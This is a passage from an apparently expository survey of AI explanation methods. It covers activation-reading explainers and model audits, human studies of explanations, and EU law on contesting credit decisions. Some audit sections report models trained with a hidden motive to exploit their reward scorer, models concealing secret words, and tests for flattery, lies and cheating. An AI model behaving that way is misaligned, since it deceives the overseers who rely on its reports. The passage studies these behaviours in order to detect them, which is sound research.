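This score does not require the descriptions to be readable. In some early runs, they became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, and by penalising the verbalizer for changing too much during later training. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their bullet points. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

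Researchers can check a description of a model's activations by editing it and seeing whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which received the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions suggested that Claude was already planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, edited related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to Claude's activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

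Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Claude nearly always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, Claude gave odd numbers more often. The edit didn't name an answer to copy, so this is better evidence that the description captured something that affected Claude's choice.

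**Uses in audits.** An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any, as though the user were a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. An oracle could have confirmed the suspicion only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

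Anthropic also gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports that the auditor uncovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% without one. The auditor had no access to the training data in either case.

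The method takes a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer requires generating about five million tokens.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, and the descriptions often include details that aren't in the text. For example, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which didn't appear in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

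Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness comes from the training goal. A text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads a librarian to exactly one book but doesn't describe the plot. The garbled early runs support their argument, because the reconstruction improved while the text became useless to a reader.

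More training may make the descriptions less reliable. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that as training went on, descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that fit a description, rather than on a single reconstruction. It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

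Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested skills that an auditor needs, such as noticing that a hint misled the model. All the scores rose early in training, but some could fall later. Developers should therefore use such tests to decide when to stop training, since the FVE can keep improving after the descriptions become less useful.

### Predictive concept decoders

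Neither of these explainers shows which part of an activation vector led to a given statement. Huang and colleagues addressed this by passing all the information through a short list of concepts. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 directions in activation space, each treated as a concept. For each token, it measures how strongly the vector points in each direction and keeps only the 16 strongest. The decoder, a copy of the target model with some extra trainable weights, receives only a question and these 16 concepts per token.

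The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions rather than ones that suit a particular answer.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The target reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the activations for the last 16 of them, and the decoder learns to predict the next 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what the target has assumed about its user, such as whether the user is married.

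A separate program describes each concept by looking at the texts that activate it most. People can use these descriptions to check surprising answers from the decoder. When the target model refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the strongest concepts mentioned legal contexts and responsibility. The same description also mentions full stops, so the concept might be active in many harmless texts too, which makes this evidence weaker.

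A second case has better support. The target model often outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's outputs described the target as considering times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the strongest in more than 90% of cases. Earlier research supports this explanation with an experiment on the model itself, in which suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error.

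An auditor who relies on the short list of 16 concepts gets answers that are easier to check but may miss a danger that the full activations reveal. Huang and colleagues used several tricks to get the target to give dangerous instructions, and tested whether the decoder could tell what the target was about to do. When the request was disguised as a dream, the decoder recognised the danger in 50% of cases, while every other method scored below 30%. With another trick, however, giving the decoder the full activations more than tripled its success rate. The full activations also worked best for revealing the secret hint about prime numbers.

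### Vague answers, invented details and nearby text

Three months after the first paper on activation oracles, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the published oracles on safety-related tasks (*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, 2026). They asked the oracles about a model's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems, and another language model judged 49.4% of the 77 answers vague or generic. An answer such as "the model is unsure about its calculation" is hard to prove wrong and gives a researcher very little information.

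The oracle often made up its more specific answers. When the target was solving a problem about arranging plates around a table, the oracle gave an answer that mentioned the letters in "BANANA", which belong to a different textbook problem about arrangements. When the researchers asked what answer the target would give to arithmetic problems, the oracle kept giving "10" and "12", even when the right answer was −8,369.

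Correct answers can be misleading too. The oracle's main training task is to recover nearby text, so it may reconstruct the words around an activation and answer from those. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. For example, if the target has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle describes the target as uncertain about modular arithmetic, a person could have guessed that from the transcript.

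To rule this out, they needed cases with the same words but different activations. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's reasoning about both problems in a pair. The activations for such a phrase differ because the model has processed a different problem. The oracle still gave the same answer for both problems about whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

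The oracles had some successes. When the researchers altered a target model's activations to make it write slightly more like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a reader of the text could.

In June 2026, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, responded with an improved training method in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. The biggest improvement came from new questions. A language model splits a target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from the target's activations on it. The new oracles also read five neighbouring layers instead of one, train on text the target wrote, and receive the activations at twice the strength.

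Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of tests with scores adjusted for guessing, to measure progress. The new questions alone raised the average score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Doubling the strength of the activations raised the score for avoiding invented details from 79% to 85%. The researchers describe the oracles as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use.

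They also argue that some earlier tests made oracles look worse than they were. On a test of whether a model was flattering its user, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct, which produced an AUC of 0.83. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Jakkli and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.60 on their own flattery test, although they used just 20 prompts.

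Users can reduce errors without new training by asking the same question repeatedly and keeping only answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues took ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept the result only if at least eight agreed. Unfiltered answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right.

For 1,000 questions, the filter leaves 194 answers, of which about 183 are correct. Without it, a user would get about 466 correct answers and 534 wrong ones. An auditor who must act on a single answer would probably prefer the filter, while one collecting ideas to test might not. The filter only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so an oracle that answers "12" to every arithmetic problem would pass it.

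The reply doesn't rule out text inversion either. Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues trained a model on the same tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They tried this only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also cites research in which models solved standard tests of this kind without access to the target model's internals. If these results hold up, someone monitoring a model could often just read the transcript. An oracle could still be useful for comparing two models that have read the same text, or for finding where in a network some information is stored.

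### Can a model explain itself better than another model can?

All three designs start from a copy of the target. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether starting from a copy helps. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model can learn to explain its own computations more accurately than other models can learn to explain them.

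They got the correct answers by experiment. They recorded which texts activated a given direction, replaced activations with those from another text to see how the output changed, and removed parts of the prompt, much as LIME removes words. They then trained several models to predict the results of these experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For the first kind of question, the scores out of 100 were:

| Model that explains Llama-3.1-8B | Match with reference descriptions | Accuracy on complete activation vectors |
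|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a larger version | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after learning to convert the smaller model's vectors | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The second column measures how well the descriptions predict where in a text a vector will be active. Llama-3.1-8B explained its own vectors better than a model almost nine times its size did. But the earlier version did equally well, and the larger model improved a lot once it had learned to convert the vectors. The advantage therefore seems to come from having a similar internal format. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes this argument about such studies in general and concludes that they aren't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

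Predicting what a model will do is a different test, because an outsider can learn about behaviour from examples. Results conflict on whether a model has an advantage in explaining or predicting its own behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two models learned from the same data to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's answers, and neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

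The largest advantage for a model's own weights comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), published in November. The study added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to answer questions about what the same model does in its usual role as an assistant. Researchers can check the answers against the assistant's actual behaviour. On tests such as detecting flattery, lies and cheating on programming tasks, the average AUCs were:

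| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's own weights | 0.907 |
| A more capable outside model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row is meant to show that the observer's advantage comes from sharing weights with the assistant and not just from its training data. But both of those models did much worse than an outside model without this training, so the training may have suited them badly. The study also covers only one assistant and leaves open whether the observer reads internal states or has just learned to predict the assistant well.

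Sharing weights can also be a disadvantage if the target has learned to hide something. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles for models that conceal a secret word. According to a post about the same study, an oracle built on such a model rarely recovered that model's own word. But Anthropic built its autoencoder from the model with the hidden motive, and the autoencoder still helped to expose the motive. Karvonen and colleagues avoided the risk by training their oracles on the original model and using them on the versions with secrets. The results for Llama-3-8B suggest that an auditor may lose little accuracy by training the explainer on a close relative of the target.

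## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still not help its reader. Developers want explanations that help them find faults, loan officers and doctors want to know when to follow a model's advice, and people like Nora want to know how to respond to a decision. Asking people whether they like an explanation doesn't show whether it helps them. Novices rated Pyreal's explanations more useful than unconverted ones, and people looked up answers faster with TalkToModel, but neither result shows that anyone made a better decision. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing a model's weights often made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

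### Finding faults in a model

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested explanations on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants chose between the two classifiers of posts about Christianity and atheism. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants, who saw explanations from either LIME or a simpler method. With both methods, people were good at picking the classifier that worked better on new web pages, even though the other one had higher test accuracy. But every participant saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have chosen from the documents and predictions alone.

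In a second experiment, people improved the worse of the two classifiers. Ten participants each read explanations of ten documents and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers removed those words and retrained, producing ten new classifiers. Five more people then worked on each of these, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the new web pages rose well above the original 57.3%, although the participants hadn't seen those pages and didn't need to know anything about machine learning. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. People removed about 200 words when SP-LIME chose the documents and 157 when the choice was random.

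The best-known experiment used the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The researchers had trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. It had misclassified two of the animals, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered the same questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations of the pictures.

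| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Some of this change might have happened without the explanations, because the students looked at the pictures twice and no control group did the same without explanations. The fault was also easy to find from the pictures, which included both mistakes that hinted at it. Almost half the students had suspected the background before they saw any explanation.

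Adebayo and colleagues later tested a harder situation and found that explanations didn't help people recognise faulty dog classifiers when nobody had warned them about possible cues. So far, explanations have helped human developers mostly when the fault was visible in the cases they inspected and they recognised it as a fault, as with a religion classifier that relied on email headers.

### What should researchers compare explanations with?

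Suppose a loan officer judges 70% of applications correctly without help, and the bank's model judges 80% correctly. The officer gets 78% right when shown the model's predictions, and 79% when also shown explanations. A researcher could report that predictions and explanations together raise the officer's accuracy by nine points, that adding explanations to the predictions raises it by one point, or that the officer with both is one point less accurate than the model alone. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanations.

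Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions. The results are standardised effects:

effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation of accuracy between people.

| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 |
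| Prediction and explanation against prediction alone | 0.09 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, only studies with some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. If people's accuracy in a study has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of less than one point. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the average effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

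The small average probably doesn't conceal many large gains and losses that cancel out. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 estimates, the average barely changed, at 0.10, and most of the variation between studies disappeared. The effect didn't differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The analysis covers only accuracy, not whether explanations save time or help people learn.

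### When the model is wrong

An explanation could help an officer tell good predictions from bad ones and follow only the good ones, for instance by showing that a score depends on something irrelevant. But any explanation could also make a prediction look more convincing, even when the prediction is wrong.

In a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations helped hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received a model's predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. The researchers had built a systematic bias into some of the models.

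*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Patient Safety Learning, 2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw normal predictions with explanations. The comparison was with no AI at all, so the gain includes the benefit of the predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The explanations clearly pointed to irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians mostly failed to use this evidence that they should distrust the model.

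Newer experiments found much the same. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first saw the AI's prediction and then an explanation. The researchers told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

| | Accuracy after the prediction | Accuracy after the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 64.8% | 62.0% |
| AI was wrong | 33.7% | 33.7% |

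People could have done better in both rows. They rejected more than a third of the correct predictions, so trusting the AI too little was as much of a problem as trusting it too much. The explanations did not correct either mistake.

The form of an explanation may affect how readily people agree with it. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) tested three styles on people who used business-process predictions, some of which were wrong. Among participants who had reason to think the AI was not very accurate, counterfactuals raised the average agreement score from 3.16 to 3.48. Attributions lowered agreement whether or not people thought the AI was accurate. The researchers found signs that relying on the incorrect predictions made people less accurate.

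Language models make this risk worse because they can write explanations meant to persuade. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar for people who read neutral explanations and lower for those who read persuasive ones. So an explanation that gets more agreement from users isn't necessarily better.

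However, some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied members of the public who read radiology reports. In some cases, readers moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, even though their first answer and the AI's prediction were both wrong. The researchers think the explanations prompted people to reflect on their own judgment.

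### When do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations have mixed results for medical specialists, even when compared with predictions alone. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients with and without the disease. Only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist took part in both conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain.

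The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw maps of the image regions that influenced the model. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

The results may be mixed partly because an explanation can only help if it contains something the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments to examine this. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy in judging whether a text was deceptive, but explanations hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added little useful information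 to the text itself. The paper suggests testing people without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing.

People are bad at detecting deception. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which people working alone told fake hotel reviews from real ones with 51.1% accuracy, barely better than chance. A loan officer probably has some skill at judging applicants but no intuition for how 23 credit features combine.

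*Beyond AI advice* also tests collecting human and AI judgments independently and combining them afterwards, as an alternative to explaining the advice. People give their answers before seeing the AI's, so it can't sway them. Across 16 comparisons with explained advice, involving 1,423 people, the combined judgments were more accurate in 11. They did worse only in the hotel reviews, where the human judgments were nearly worthless. For a group of expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain AI advice, while combining independent judgments raised accuracy by three percentage points.

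People may also need practice at using explanations. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and never found out which of their answers were right, so they had no way to learn when the AI's explanations were a sign of a good prediction.

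| Studies with explanations | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Participants did not learn the right answers | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Participants learned the right answer after each case | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

These effects compare a person working with an AI system to the person or the system alone, whichever did better. The loan officer in the example would count as a failure by that standard, even though the explanations helped, so the figures aren't comparable with Haag's. They also don't prove that feedback caused the difference. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those studies may have differed in other ways.

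If feedback does matter, lending is a bad place to rely on explanations. A loan officer waits months or years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid.

### What EU law promises

People affected by a model's decision want to understand it or change it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally protects people from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect them. Where an exception allows such decisions, people can express their point of view, contest the decision, and ask for a human to intervene.

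In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score is itself a decision of this kind if another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. The rules can therefore apply to a scoring company even when a bank or a shop makes the final decision.

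The court's main ruling on explanations, in case C-203/22, came on 27 February 2025. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that people are entitled to an explanation of how the decision about them was made, and that the explanation must enable them "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

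According to the summary in MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" it applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The company doesn't have to publish its algorithm. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

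Two newer laws add to these rights. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated, so it can also cover a loan officer's decision to follow a model's recommendation. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the right starts on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, which could delay the right's practical effect.

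The rules of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The consumer can also give their own view and ask for a person to review the assessment and the decision. The directive doesn't specify which explainer, if any, a lender should use.

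### Contesting a decision or changing the next one

Suppose Nora receives a counterfactual explanation that the bank would have approved her with a debt ratio of 30%. If she accepts that the refusal was right, she can pay off debt and apply again, which researchers call recourse. If she thinks the refusal was a mistake and wants the bank to reverse it, she needs evidence that the bank got her case wrong, not advice about her debt.

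Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that common explainers rarely provide such evidence. They first define a wrong decision by the lender's own standards. The bank approves applicants whose chance of repaying is above 70%. If Nora's true chance, given her features, is 75% and the model outputs 0.64, the bank has misjudged what its own data justify, and the paper calls the decision epistemically incorrect. If the bank applies its rule correctly but refuses someone who would have repaid, the decision is normatively incorrect.

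Explanations alone don't show either kind of mistake, but people can combine explanations with common sense to look for them. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from a German credit dataset. A decision tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the requested amount a positive weight. Both results look absurd, since asking for more money should not make approval more likely.

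The example is extreme. The researchers let the tree grow without limit, and it was right about only 68% of test cases. In the dataset, 70% of applicants are good risks, so a bank could have been right more often than the tree by approving everyone.

The applicant could use the counterfactual for a kind of recourse by asking for slightly more. That would change the decision without making repayment more likely, so it isn't what Freiesleben and colleagues mean by recourse, in which the applicant also becomes a better risk. The counterfactual also doesn't prove that the original refusal was wrong. Two nearly identical requests received different decisions, so at least one decision is probably a mistake, but it could be the approval.

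### An error somewhere nearby

A small artificial model makes the point exact. Each applicant has one feature x between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment is

p(x) = x.

The lender approves anyone with a chance above 0.5, but its model estimates the chance as

2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise.

Take an applicant with x = 0.20 and the counterfactual x = 0.26:

| x | True chance | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
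|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

(Freiesleben and colleagues use a counterfactual of 0.25, but the model's estimate there is exactly 0.50, and their rule would still refuse an applicant with that estimate.) The applicant can correctly argue that two such similar people should get the same decision, but the lender can also correctly reply that both should have been refused.

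LIME provides even weaker evidence. At x = 0.6, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. LIME would show this correctly, and anyone who knew that a higher x is a good sign would notice the error. But the model is still right to approve everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, because their estimates and true chances are all above 0.5. The wrong slope therefore shows that the estimates are off, but not that any nearby decision is wrong.

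An anchor can conflict with a rule that people believe. Suppose an anchor shows that the model refuses nearly everyone with a long loan, while a banker knows that applicants with large savings are safe. If some applicants have both, the model must be wrong about some of them. The paper concludes that the conflict again reveals only an error somewhere nearby.

That conclusion is too strong for anchors. If the banker's rule is correct and covers Nora, refusing her contradicts it, and she can contest the decision with the rule alone. The paper's counterexample avoids this case by using an applicant whom the rule doesn't cover. In practice, she would have difficulty proving that the rule has no exceptions, which an anchor can't help her do.

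### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that an algorithm starts from, so the bank could repeat the process 100 times and check how each model decides Nora's case. If 35 models approve her and 65 refuse her, the estimated chance that a model from this process decides her case wrongly is at least

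min(0.35, 0.65) = 0.35.

If approval is correct, 65% of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 35% are. The paper recommends telling people about such disagreement. But these percentages describe the training process as a whole and don't show that the bank's model made the mistake. The bank could reply that most of the models agree with its decision. Even if all the models agreed, they could all be wrong, for example because they learned from the same flawed records.

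A factual error in the person's data is stronger evidence. Suppose the bank's file lists five late payments and Nora can prove there were only two. If the model approves her with the corrected number, the bank has to either reverse the decision or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Nora can make this argument only if she can see the data the bank used and run the model on a few alternative inputs.

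People can also bring up facts that weren't in the model's data. If a program flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could show earlier drafts. Nora might have a signed contract for a better-paid job. Such evidence can overturn a decision that was reasonable on the original data. But the bank has no model that includes the contract, so she has to persuade a person that it changes her chance of repaying.

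To support this, the paper offers a proof that an ideal decision-maker with more evidence never makes more mistakes on average. The proof holds when the approval threshold is 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank requires at least a 70% chance of repayment, and 71% of applicants would repay. With no other evidence, it approves everyone and is wrong about 29%. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups. In the larger group, which is 90% of the total, 69% would repay, and in the smaller group 89% would. The bank now refuses the larger group and is wrong about 63% of all applicants. The new policy can still be better for the bank, because a 70% threshold implies that a default costs it more than twice as much as turning away a good borrower. Extra evidence reduces the cost of mistakes to the lender, which may not be what applicants care about.

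Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to these kinds of evidence. The right to express one's point of view fits with letting people submit new facts, and the duty to correct inaccurate data requires that people can see their data. They read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include trying other inputs and learning how uncertain the decision was. Courts may not accept every part of this reading. Providing this access would also be expensive, since lenders would have to train extra models, answer queries and review what applicants send in.

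### Letting people choose the counterfactuals

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard for contestability. They hold that information makes a decision contestable if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it doesn't prove that the decision should be reversed.

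Counterfactuals can meet this standard in cases of discrimination. A job applicant has grounds to demand a review if the model would have invited him to an interview had he been white, with everything else the same. This holds even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection, or if a smaller change would also have reversed it. Explainers designed for recourse are unlikely to find this counterfactual, because they search for changes that people can make, and the counterfactuals that matter for discrimination usually involve traits that people can't change. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

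Huang and Grote also discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder. Employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could confirm that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered his result and was irrelevant to the work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support this. Another applicant with the same result might not, so the same counterfactual can be useful to one person and useless to another.

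An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to reveal can leave out the awkward ones. Providing all of them isn't practical either, because features can matter in combination. Changing only a woman's race or only her sex might make no difference, while changing both would get her an interview. Three protected features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

Huang and Grote propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves. Someone who suspects discrimination could change her race, then her sex, then both, and see the model's output each time. The organisation would limit the number of queries, because with enough answers a person could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Since most people don't know which questions are worth asking, a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help them decide.

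The method is poorly suited to finding clerical errors. A mortgage applicant whose debt ratio is wrong in the bank's records would discover the error only if she asked about that feature. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct.

Like Freiesleben and colleagues, they conclude that a person needs access to the model, not just an explanation someone else has selected. Neither paper tests its proposal on people, and case workers would be expensive. Queries could also help people game the model by changing whatever raises their score without lowering their actual risk. Huang and Grote warn that already privileged people would find this easiest.
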